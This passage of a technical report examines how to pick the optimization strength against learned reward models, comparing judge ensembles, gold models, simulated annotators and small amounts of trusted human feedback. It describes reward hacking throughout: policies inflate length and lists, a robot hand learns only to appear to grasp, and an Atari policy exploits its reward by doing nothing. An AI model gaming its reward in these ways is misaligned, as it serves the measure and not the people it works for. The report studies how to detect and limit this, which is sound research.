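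A direct test would take fairly little compute because Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models. Researchers could train against a reward model from one seed, choose β with a judge from another, and measure the regret with a gold model.

### Errors that every judge shares

Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c shared by all judges and a part u of its own. If the parts are independent, with variances 0.8 and 0.2, each judge has a typical error of √(0.8 + 0.2) = 1. But the judges' scores differ only through u, so their spread is √0.2, or about 0.45. The table compares this panel with one that has no shared error.

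| Variance of shared part | Variance of own part | Spread between judges | Typical error of one judge | Typical error of the mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

The panel whose judges disagree less than half as much has a mean with about twice the error. A team that treated the spread of 0.45 as the whole error would expect the mean of five judges to be off by about 0.2, but the actual error is 0.92. Adding more judges, however many, would not bring it below 0.89.

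*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of independent judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1.25.

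They also prove that a team can't determine the shared part of the judges' errors from the scores alone. If we add any function of the outputs that averages zero to the true reward and subtract it from every judge's error, every score stays the same, so no statistic calculated from the scores can distinguish the two cases. To estimate the shared part, a team needs outside information about quality or an assumption about the errors.

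The same limit applies to theoretical arguments for averaging. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if a learned reward is close to the true one on the base model's outputs, gains on the learned reward carry over to the true one. Averaging brings the learned reward closer to the true one, but it can't remove the errors that the reward models share.

Shared errors are easy to find. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, about 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data contained a list, but training raised the share to roughly 50%, both with each of three ensemble members as the reward model and with the ensemble itself. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A penalty on disagreement doesn't prevent this, because the reward models all extrapolate in the same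 way once outputs are far from the training data.

Even models from different developers share some errors. Wang and colleagues found that their Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models both scored responses about the same whether or not the responses adopted a user's wrong suggestion, but the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for responses that did. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on school mathematics problems with the average score from four language models as its reward. The four came from different developers, and one was the model being trained. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average score continued to rise.

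Wang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between reward models helps locate errors. They checked some training responses against the gold score, chosen either at random or because the training reward model scored them much higher than a model from the other family did. Random checks were as efficient per check as targeted ones.

### Judges from a single demonstrator

The reward models' shared error is likely to be large when they are all fitted to one person's demonstrations. Maximum-entropy rewards fitted to two halves of the record have the same modelling errors, so adding demonstrations brings the two fits closer together without removing those errors. With enough data, the two rewards' scores never diverge, and choosing β by the held-out score always gives the smallest value.

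A team could instead look for different rewards that explain the same behaviour. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, aim to estimate this whole set of rewards. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample rewards that could explain the demonstrations, with a higher chance of drawing those that explain them better. They use the samples to bound how far a policy could fall short of the best one, and give examples of choosing between policies by this risk. They tested the method on grid navigation and simulated driving.

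Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made the approach fast enough for Atari games. Their method requires some of the demonstrations to be ranked against each other. It trains a network to summarize each game screen as a short list of features, freezes the network, and represents the reward as a weighted sum of those features. It then samples weights according to how well they reproduce the rankings, and can generate 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

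To score a policy under each sample, the team multiplies the sample's weights by the policy's expected feature totals, which an offline team would have to estimate from the log. It can then rank the policies by a low percentile of their scores instead of the average. In the Atari tests, these lower bounds exposed a policy that exploited the learned reward by doing nothing.

This could give a usable rule for β, because the sampled rewards should disagree more about policies that move further from the demonstrations. But the choice depends on how widely the samples spread. Suppose the sampled rewards for treatment C are normal with mean 5, and the team ranks policies by the fifth percentile of their scores. The team picks β = 1 if the standard deviation is 1, picks β = 2 if it is 3, and keeps the clinician's policy if it is 5. When the record contains no case of C, the spread comes from the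 prior and the assumed model of how clinicians choose, so those assumptions in effect determine β.

To get judges with different errors, a team has to change what the judges share. It could give one judge different features or a different model of how people choose, or fit it to rankings or patient outcomes instead of actions. It could also use records from other demonstrators, such as clinicians at a hospital that routinely stocks C. Each change removes only the errors caused by the part it replaces. If clinicians everywhere avoid C because it is new, a judge's estimate of C's value is still a guess, even when the judge is fitted to another hospital's records.

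## Gold models as stand-ins for the true reward

Gao and colleagues could see where overoptimization began because they defined the true reward as a gold model's score. They used this model to label the training data and later to evaluate the policies. A large language model can also serve as the gold model.

Later papers use this setup to compare reward models. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), for example, the gold score of policies trained against an ordinary reward model rose slowly and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. With the paper's own reward model, the gold score rose throughout training.

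A team can also use a gold model to choose β for a real system. In that case, people labelled the data, so the gold model only estimates the true reward. It is a held-out judge like those in the previous section, but larger or more capable than the learned reward.

### What the gold model has to get right

Let V be a policy's true value and e the amount by which the gold model overrates it on average. The gold model picks the strength β_g with the highest V + e, while the best strength is β*. Since β_g scores at least as high as β*,

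V(β*) − V(β_g) ≤ e(β_g) − e(β*)

The selection regret is at most the difference between the gold model's errors on the selected policy and on the best candidate. Selection still finds the best candidate if the gold model overestimates every candidate's reward by the same amount, but it can go wrong if the error grows as β falls.

The invented sweep from the first section had true values of 50, 60, 70, 68 and 20 for β from 4 down to 0.25. Suppose a gold model overrates these policies by 0, 1, 3, 8 and 40. Its scores are then 50, 61, 73, 76 and 60. The highest is at β = 0.5, and choosing that policy gives a regret of 2. If the gold model overrates the last policy by 60 instead, the highest score is at β = 0.25, and the regret is 50. Both gold models give the first four policies the same scores, so testing them on responses close to the reference would not distinguish them.

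Gao and colleagues list two reasons why their synthetic setting might not match reality. Reward models may share errors, and labels can differ from what people actually want. For the second, they cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on such labels would also reward the appearance of grasping.

### Simulated annotators against crowdworkers

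In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared model judges with people directly. They took a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations and trained it further with several methods, once with labels from crowdworkers and once with labels from simulated annotators. The simulated annotators were 13 prompts to three OpenAI models, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels to imitate human inconsistency. Each policy's score was the share of 805 instructions on which a judge preferred its response to that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

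The ranking of methods trained and judged with simulated annotators had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human annotators. This is good evidence that the simulator can help choose a training method. It is weaker evidence that the simulator can help choose β, because the systems compared ranged from a human win rate of 6.5% for the raw LLaMA model to 69.8% for GPT-4, and the candidates in a sweep over β are usually much closer together. Without the models trained outside the study, the correlation was 0.94.

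The team also asked people to judge policies trained on simulated labels, which tests the judge on optimized outputs.

| Policy | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO, noisy simulated labels | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO, labels from a single GPT-4 prompt | – | 50% |
| PPO, human labels | – | 55% |

The simulated judges rated the model 10 points better after it was trained on their own noisy labels, but people rated it the same or slightly worse. In terms of the regret bound, the judge's error grew by about 11 points between the starting model and the trained one, which is as large as the whole improvement people saw from training on human labels.

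The simulated judges agreed with the majority human vote 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single person. So a judge can agree with people on ordinary pairs about as often as another person does and still misjudge the effect of optimization.

Some of the disagreement may involve style or accuracy. Simulated annotators and people both favored length, preferring the longer of two responses 64% and 62% of the time, respectively. Over 80 steps of PPO, the average response grew from 278 characters to 863 with simulated labels and 624 with human ones. When asked who made Berlin, the policy trained on simulated labels gave a long, confident history in which Celtic tribes founded the city in the first century BC. Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their training improved factual accuracy.

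### Clean labels can hide the peak

With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued, and the same happened with noisy simulated labels. When a single GPT-4 prompt was used for both labelling and judging, the decline disappeared. Best-of-1,024 sampling then looked much better than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO. The single prompt agreed with people more often than the noisy simulated annotators did, so choosing a simulator by its agreement rate would have led to the wrong conclusion about how far to optimize.

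The GPT-4 annotator was too consistent. Its individual labels differed from its own majority vote about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. In further tests, random label flips caused most of the overoptimization, and varying the annotators without flips caused none.

The flips may have mattered so much because they reduce the information in each comparison. If each label flips with probability q, a comparison carries at most (1 − 2q)² as much information about the difference in reward. At a flip rate of 25%, where overoptimization appeared, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons carry at most as much information as 2,500 unflipped ones. At 17.5%, where it did not appear, the limit is about 4,200. The figure of 2,500 is near the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed, although the two setups are too different to compare closely.

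Dubois and colleagues chose a 25% noise rate because it was the lowest they tested that produced overoptimization. The simulator's agreement with people about whether a peak exists therefore came partly from this choice. A team that picked β in such a simulator would be relying on a noise rate already adjusted to match human results.

Gao and colleagues used clean labels after finding that labels drawn at random according to the scores gave noisier results. Because the labels were clean, their fitted peaks may come at a larger KL than a team should expect with the same number of human labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used both clean and noisy labels and found the same general relation between data and reward with each. This supports the shape of the law but doesn't give the best KL budget for human labels.

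GPT-4 may still be able to detect overoptimization as a judge. Rafailov and colleagues trained on preferences from people, used GPT-4 only to compare the results, and saw win rates rise and then fall. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, the annotator that judged the results had also supplied the training labels, which made its preferences easy to learn. Rafailov and colleagues still found a decline, possibly a worse one, after correcting for response length, so GPT-4's reaction to length probably doesn't explain it.

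### Whether the best strength carried over

In a rare comparison, AlpacaFarm also tuned the KL coefficient β separately for human and simulated labels, and settled on 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. Training on human labels with the simulated value would therefore apply a penalty ten times weaker than the one tuned for human labels.

Differences in reward scale may explain part of this gap. Noisier labels lead to smaller learned rewards, which need a smaller β for the same effect. Human labels differed from the majority vote 35% of the time, and the noisy simulator's labels differed 43% of the time. If these were the error rates on a typical pair, the fitted reward differences would be log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 and log(0.57/0.43) = 0.28, so scale would account for roughly a factor of a little over two. The paper notes that the right coefficient also depends on when training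 stops. It doesn't report scores for the values it rejected, so the regret from copying 0.002 is unknown.

The best length of training carried over better from simulated to human labels. With both, performance peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 planned steps. Since KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, that range covers a factor of four in KL. For best-of-n, the choice of n made little difference in human evaluation. The win rate was 51% for n = 16 and 50.7% for n = 1,024, even though the formula gives KL distances of 1.8 and 5.9 nats.

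Dubois and colleagues used the simulator to find a range of settings and then trained on human preferences within that range. This is safer than using a gold model to choose the final β, provided the range is wide enough. For example, a range within a factor of three of 0.002 would have excluded 0.02.

The main argument for the simulator is its lower cost. Judging one model with crowdworkers cost $242, so they could judge a five-policy sweep for about $1,200. Judging 40 saved checkpoints for each β would cost about $48,000 with crowdworkers and about $1,900 with simulated judges. But the savings depend on having a judge much more capable than the policies, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge developers of state-of-the-art models won't have.

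### A sweep in which the smallest β won

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied β directly in creative writing. Their gold model is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the higher-voted story in each pair as better. It agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to judge stories, using the gold model's labels. To train the policy, they repeatedly had one of these judges compare two new stories from the current policy, then updated the policy on the judge's choices with an online version of DPO.

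They tried β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, and measured quality with Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins in pairwise comparisons. The peak gold rating generally rose as β fell, from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. On the usual Elo scale, a 765-point gap would mean winning about 99% of comparisons.

Using this gold model, a team would choose β = 0.002, the smallest value in the grid, and would have reason to try even smaller ones. Raychev and colleagues say only that the result favours smaller values within the range they tested, and they don't identify a best β or a safe KL limit.

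Readers might not make the same choice. The gold model labelled the smaller judges' training data, so a bias in the gold model can pass to the judges and then to the policy, and the gold model will score the result highly. In one setting at the default β, 94% of the outputs from the highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. A reader who saw two stories at a time might also miss this repetition, but someone who read ten would notice it.

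Raychev and colleagues checked some of the gold model's rankings with a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The check compared policies trained with two kinds of judge, one that gives only a verdict and one that reasons first, rather than different values of β. The gold model preferred the verdict-only policies by 135 Elo points in one of the two settings checked and 269 in the other, which on the usual scale implies about 60 wins in 80 comparisons. The second judge gave them 42 wins, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 63%. The researchers call this inconclusive about which kind of training judge is better, but it does suggest that the large margins depend on using the gold model as the judge, at least for the most optimized outputs.

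They also describe a way the error could grow. On unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges might revert to the preferences of the models they started from. Since the gold model and the verdict-only judges started from similar models, they would agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. One could test this by measuring agreement between the gold model and the model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on policy outputs from early and late in training. A rise in agreement would be a warning, though low agreement wouldn't prove that the gold model was right.

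### Benchmarks for choosing the gold model

A team that wants a gold model might choose the reward model with the highest score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report that scores on their benchmark, which uses new human prompts, correlate strongly with performance in later use. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained language models with different reward models, then collected human preferences on a crowdsourcing platform to see which of 12 reward-model metrics best predicted the results.

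These benchmarks can help rule out weak reward models, but they give each reward model only one score, and a sweep produces several policies from the same reward model. To choose β, the team needs to know how accurate the gold model is on each policy's outputs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions the usual practice of measuring accuracy on a fixed set of preferences, because it is unclear how well that accuracy predicts the optimized policy's performance.

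Raychev and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on human-written stories was a poor guide to how it behaved on optimized ones. When they trained policies with successive checkpoints of the same 4-billion-parameter judge, the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy on the gold labels produced a better policy, by gold rating, than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but verdict-only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. These results concern judges used for training. A judge used only for selection faces less pressure because the policy doesn't learn from it.

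*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that comparing average learned and gold rewards misses differences among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training more. It instead puts the two rewards on a common scale and compares their full distributions every 300 training steps. This might reveal a problem before the average gold score falls, but it relies on the same gold model.

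### Simulators in control and robotics

In control tasks, a simulator's score usually serves as the gold reward. Laidlaw and colleagues defined the true reward in their traffic simulator as the negative of total commute time, and could calculate it for every policy. Such a score is a formula, so it is exact inside the simulator, and its errors come from what the simulator and the formula leave out.

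The reference policy in that task was based on a common model of human driving. Real drivers may differ from the model, and the coefficient depends on the correlation between learned and true reward over the reference's behaviour. If that correlation is 0.9 for simulated drivers and 0.5 for real ones, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives 0.44σ in the simulator and 0.87σ on the road, so a penalty tuned in the simulator would be about half as strong as it should be on the road. Mandlekar and colleagues didn't test alternative settings in their trials on real robots, so those trials can't show how much harm such a mismatch does.

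A patient simulator could help the clinician only if it were right about treatment C. When the records contain no case of C, the simulator's value for C comes from whoever built the simulator. A medical trial of C would be a good source for that value, but extrapolation from A and B would not.

A team with only demonstrations can run its own version of the laboratory experiment by treating its fitted reward as the truth. It generates artificial demonstrations from that reward, fits a second reward to them, and finds which β scores highest on the first reward. This requires no trial runs for one-step choices, while longer tasks need a simulator learned from the log. The resulting β accounts for error from limited data, but it will tend to be too small because the artificial demonstrator chooses exactly as the fitting method assumes. That makes the reward too easy to learn, as it is with clean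 labels from a single GPT-4 prompt.

Generating the artificial demonstrations can at least reveal a bad assumption. Under the maximum-entropy model with α = 1, a clinician who valued A, B and C at 1, 0 and 5 would choose C about 98% of the time. The real clinician chooses it 1% of the time, so either the learned reward or the model of how clinicians choose must be wrong. The team could then make the artificial clinician avoid C for reasons unrelated to its value, such as cost, and measure how much the best β changes.

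## Using a small amount of trusted feedback

Gold models can score many policies with little effort, but their scores are least certain for the most optimized policies. A team can check those policies directly by collecting some judgements from people it trusts or measuring some real outcomes. The simplest way is to have people compare the candidates' outputs, much as Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings to tune β for InstructGPT. This is easy to arrange for language models, and it can also work offline for one-step decisions, because a reviewer can judge the treatment a policy proposes for a patient in the dataset without the patient receiving it.

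### What a human-rated sweep costs

Suppose reviewers see one output from each of two policies and choose the better one. If the policies are equally good, each should win 50% of the time. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal policies. The number of comparisons it needs is

n = [(1.96·√(0.5·0.5) + 0.84·√(0.55·0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

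Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, 0.84 to the 80% chance, and 0.05 is the difference in win rate. Halving that difference quadruples the number of comparisons needed, so detecting a win rate of 52.5% takes about 3,100. If careless reviewers reverse a quarter of their verdicts at random, a true win rate of 55% looks like 52.5% and also takes about 3,100 comparisons to detect.

For a sweep of six values of β, the total depends on what the team wants to show.

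| Design | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Each of six policies against the reference | 4,700 |
| The same, with the 5% risk covering all six tests together | 7,200 |
| Every pair among the six policies | 11,700 |
| The same, with the 5% risk covering all 15 tests together | 21,300 |

The designs in the first two rows show which policies beat the reference, but not which of the six is best. Distinguishing a policy that beats the reference 60% of the time from one that beats it 65% takes about 1,470 comparisons per policy.

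Crowdworkers cost Dubois and colleagues about 30 cents per comparison, so 4,700 comparisons would cost about $1,400. A specialist who needs five minutes per comparison would take almost 400 hours to do them all.

Picking a policy takes far fewer comparisons than proving that it is better. If one of two policies has a true win rate of 55%, about 70 comparisons give an 80% chance that it comes out ahead. A knockout tournament among six policies has five matches, so at 70 comparisons each it takes 350. The worse policy will win some matches, but mostly when the two are nearly equal, so the regret is small. The team would still need about 780 comparisons to claim that the winner beats the clinician. These should be new, because a winner's tournament results usually make it look slightly better than it is.

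The team could also use its labels to estimate ρ or θ for the formulas that require them.

### Finding the peak from one labelled sample

Comparing candidates directly requires outputs from every candidate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that chooses n for best-of-n sampling and the settings of two related samplers. It uses true scores only for the reference policy's outputs, collected once before deciding how hard to optimize.

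The team draws responses from the reference and gives each one a learned score and a true score. It then replaces each learned score with its percentile u, so that u = 0.9 means a higher learned score than 90% of the reference's responses. The percentile of the response that best-of-n picks has density n·u^(n−1), whatever the reward model. If r*(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward of best-of-n is

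∫ r*(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

The same labelled responses therefore give an estimate for every n. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the derivative is zero:

∫ r*(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

For example, suppose the true reward equals u for the lower 95% of responses and is 0 for the top 5%. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then n/(n+1) · 0.95^(n+1), which rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 0.62 at n = 4 and falls to 0.07 at n = 50.

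Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring those with higher learned scores. At the best setting, the covariance between true reward and percentile is zero. This is the earlier condition for β, with percentiles in place of learned rewards. Best-of-Poisson is ordinary best-of-n with a random n. At the same average percentile, its KL divergence from the reference is within 0.007 nats of the exponential tilt's, so the labelled sample can also be used to find roughly the best tilt of the percentiles. However, that tilt's KL can't be used as the limit for a reinforcement-learning run.

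Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which seems too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 below the 50th percentile, 0 from the 50th to the 90th, 1 from the 90th to the 99th, and 0 above that. The expected true reward starts at 0.59, falls to 0.37 at n = 3, rises to 0.71 at n = 25, and is back at 0.37 by n = 100. A program that searches for a zero derivative could stop at the low point near n = 3. The claim does hold for best-of-n if the average true reward rises with the percentile and then falls. Calculating the whole curve avoids the problem and takes no extra labels.

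The number of labels is a bigger concern because, for large n, the estimate depends mostly on the few responses with the highest learned scores. M labels are then equivalent to only about M·(2n−1)/n² equally weighted ones, or about 6 for 200 labels and n = 64. A team that expects the peak at a large n should label more of the high-scoring responses and correct for the uneven sampling.

The experiments had plenty of true scores. In one, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the learned and true scores disagree at the top of the range. When they disagreed only in the top 5%, well-tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In another, a gold model scored 12,600 responses to each prompt, and small models trained on its preferences supplied the learned rewards. HedgeTune found the peaks in true reward,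 but people could never label that many responses, so these results don't show how well it would work with a few hundred human scores.

HedgeTune suits an offline team in that it needs no output from a new policy. But the labelled sample has to include the outputs that optimization will favour. If the clinician's records contain no case of treatment C, reviewers have to judge C separately.

### Calibrating the departure from a safe policy

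*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measured loss, such as a complication, a false claim or a failed experiment. The user sets the highest acceptable average loss, α, and the method calculates how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. The initial measurements come from the safe policy's actions, before the new policy acts.

The method starts with a safe policy π_0, whose average loss is at most α, and an optimized policy π, which the team may have trained in any way. It combines them by capping how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe one would:

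π_c(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), c · π_0(a | x) )

The paper calls the cap β, but a larger cap allows more departure, the opposite of β in this report, so it is c here. A very small c gives back the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the optimized policy unchanged. To choose c, the algorithm works through a list of caps from the smallest up:

1. Weight each logged action by π_c/π_0, as in importance sampling.
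2. Add an imaginary observation with the largest weight any action could have and the worst possible loss, B.
3. Calculate the weighted average loss. If it is at most α, try the next cap. Otherwise, stop and use the previous cap.

The imaginary observation accounts for the next action, whose loss nobody knows yet. The search direction matters because the loss may not rise steadily with the cap. If the team started from the aggressive end, it could accept a large cap that looked safe by chance.

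To use the capped policy, the team draws an action from π and accepts it with probability min(1, c·π_0/π). If it rejects the action, it draws again.

In the clinician example, suppose the records cover 2,000 patients, of whom 990 received treatment A, 990 received B, and 20 received C. Complications followed 10% of the A and B treatments and 6 of the 20 C treatments. The hospital will accept a complication rate of 15%, and the optimized policy is the one trained at β = 1.

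| Cap c | Probability of C | Estimated complication rate | True value if C is worth 5 | True value if C is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 10.4% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 12.0% | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 13.7% | 1.38 | −0.15 |
| 14 | 0.20 | 14.9% | 1.59 | −0.43 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 15.2% | 1.64 | −0.49 |
| no cap | 0.45 | 20.7% | 2.64 | −1.83 |

The algorithm chooses a cap of 14, whatever C is worth. If C is worth −5 for a reason other than complications, such as chronic pain that the records omit, the chosen policy meets the complication limit but is much worse than the clinician, whose value is 0.45. The method controls the loss it measures and doesn't look for the policy with the highest true reward. A team could bring the measured loss closer to the true reward by having reviewers mark which logged decisions were unacceptable and using those marks as the loss.

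The paper proves that the average loss of the capped policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one observation replaces another. If ε is 2% in the example, the limit is 16.7% instead of 15%. Most of the hospital's records hardly affect the cap, but one more complication among the 20 patients who received C would lower it from 14 to 11.

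This guarantee holds for finite samples and doesn't require a correct model of the loss. It does require that the safe policy really is safe, that the loss is bounded, and that future patients resemble past ones. Both policies must give some probability to the same actions, and the team must know those probabilities. The guarantee holds on average over patients and over the logs the team might have collected, so it doesn't cover any particular patient.

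After several rounds of data collection, the exact weights require too much computation. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating the past policies as one mixture and estimating the largest weight from samples, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they ran. An offline team that knows the demonstrator's probabilities only from a clone has another source of error. The method also assumes that the policy's choices don't affect which situations arise. In a long task, the team would have to treat a whole trajectory as one action, which would make the weights very uneven.

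The experiments measured the loss of every action tried:

- In active learning, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets. The method held the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target while prediction error fell.
- In a synthetic version of molecule design, a small language model proposed sequences and trained on the results for 20 rounds. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The method controlled that rate, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit.
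- In a two-dimensional search problem with a limit of 40%, the method stayed well below the limit. A standard constrained optimizer exceeded it at all three of its settings, and its reward was similar or slightly lower.

Prinster and colleagues suggest that control improved the designs because the model wasted fewer trials on sequences that broke the rules. Such sequences also earned no useful reward, so reducing the loss also increased the reward. That needn't happen when a learned reward is wrong for some other reason. A limit above 60% is also far looser than a hospital would accept. In another experiment, on medical question answering, a related method kept the share of false claims at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%. That method filters claims from finished answers, so the result isn't evidence about controlling a policy.

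### Watching an outside score during training

Feedback can also come during training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for cloud platforms that train many language models at once. At regular checkpoints, the platform scores each model on an outside evaluation, such as a benchmark or its win rate on held-out preferences. If the score falls at two checkpoints in a row, the platform stops the run and keeps the best checkpoint.

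| Rule | Overoptimized runs caught | Healthy runs stopped | Stopped runs that were overoptimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the outside score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |

All of these runs were simulated, with scores computed from formulas and no language model trained. In 60% of the runs with a learned reward, the formula made quality peak between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then drop. In the rest, quality kept improving. The training loss levelled off at about the same time in both kinds of run, so a rule based on loss was unlikely to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is one on records of real training runs.

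The 64.5% false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of jobs. The fixed-point rule stops every run with a learned reward, healthy or not. Its rate is below 100% apparently because the healthy runs include other kinds of training job that it never stops. When runs with a learned reward made up only 20% of the jobs, the rule's false-alarm rate was 9.7%. If all of EvalStop's false alarms were also in runs with a learned reward, it stopped about 2.3% of the healthy runs of that kind.

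The simulation is more useful for showing how accurate the outside score needs to be. With a standard error of 0.03 in each score, the rule caught 97.6% of overoptimized runs and stopped 2.9% of healthy ones. At 0.05 the figures were 88.9% and 7.2%, and at 0.12 they were 69.6% and 14.0%. If the score were a human win rate, a standard error of 0.05 would take about 100 comparisons per checkpoint, and 0.03 would take about 280. With a checkpoint every 15% of training, one run would need roughly 600 comparisons at 0.05 or 1,700 at 0.03. The simulated drops were large, between 0.10 and 0.30, and a smaller drop would take more comparisons to detect.

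In the simulation, the outside score was true quality plus random noise. A real benchmark may share errors with the learned reward, as a held-out reward model can. The rule also requires outputs from the policy at every checkpoint. An offline team can get these for one-step decisions, but usually not for long tasks.

### Letting the user set the strength

*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2022) presents LION, a method that trains one policy for all regularization strengths, so users can choose the strength once the policy is in use. The policy takes the current state and a number λ between 0 and 1 as inputs. At λ = 0 it should imitate the logged behaviour, and at λ = 1 it optimizes reward without being constrained to that behaviour.

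LION first trains a clone of the logged policy and several simulators, all from the log. It then runs the new policy in the simulators with randomly chosen values of λ, and trains it to maximize the discounted sum of

λ · (predicted reward) − (1 − λ) · (squared distance from the clone's action)

This is equivalent to setting β = (1 − λ)/λ, with squared distance as the penalty. The predicted reward is the lowest prediction among the simulators, to guard against errors in any one of them. Most of the sampled values of λ are near 0 or 1, because Swazinna and colleagues found the extremes harder to learn than the values in between. An extra penalty keeps the policy close to the logged actions at λ = 0.

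The user starts at λ = 0 and checks that the policy behaves like the old one. They then raise λ in small steps, watch the system's performance, and go back to the previous setting if it drops. None of this requires retraining the policy.

Swazinna and colleagues tested LION on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial control problem. The performance curves usually had a single peak. At its best λ, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of the datasets. For three datasets, they also worked out where a user who raised λ in steps of 0.05 would stop.

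| Logged behaviour | λ where the user stops | Return with LION | Return with separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Optimized, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The last column is for MOPO, an earlier offline algorithm that needs a separate policy for each strength. MOPO policies for neighbouring strengths often behaved very differently, so performance soon dropped and the user stopped after one step or none. Training one policy for all strengths made behaviour change more smoothly, which makes it easier to find the peak in small steps.

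LION was tested with logged rewards, so the tests don't cover errors in a learned reward. The same search could still correct for such errors, because the user responds to how the system actually performs. This requires online evaluation, but the search starts from familiar behaviour and the user can stop at any time.

The method assumes that the user can recognize good performance, sees the results soon enough to react, and can tolerate a period of worse performance. An operator who watches a machine's fuel consumption may meet all three conditions. A clinician whose patients' outcomes take a year to appear would have to wait a year at each step.

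Small steps are also hard to evaluate. Suppose C is worth −5 and a hospital moves from the clinician's own policy to β = 5, which lowers the average true value from 0.445 to 0.416. The value varies so much between patients that the hospital would need about 14,000 patients under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Moving straight to β = 2 would reduce that number to about 280, but 8.5% of the patients under the new policy would get C, compared with 2.4% at β = 5.
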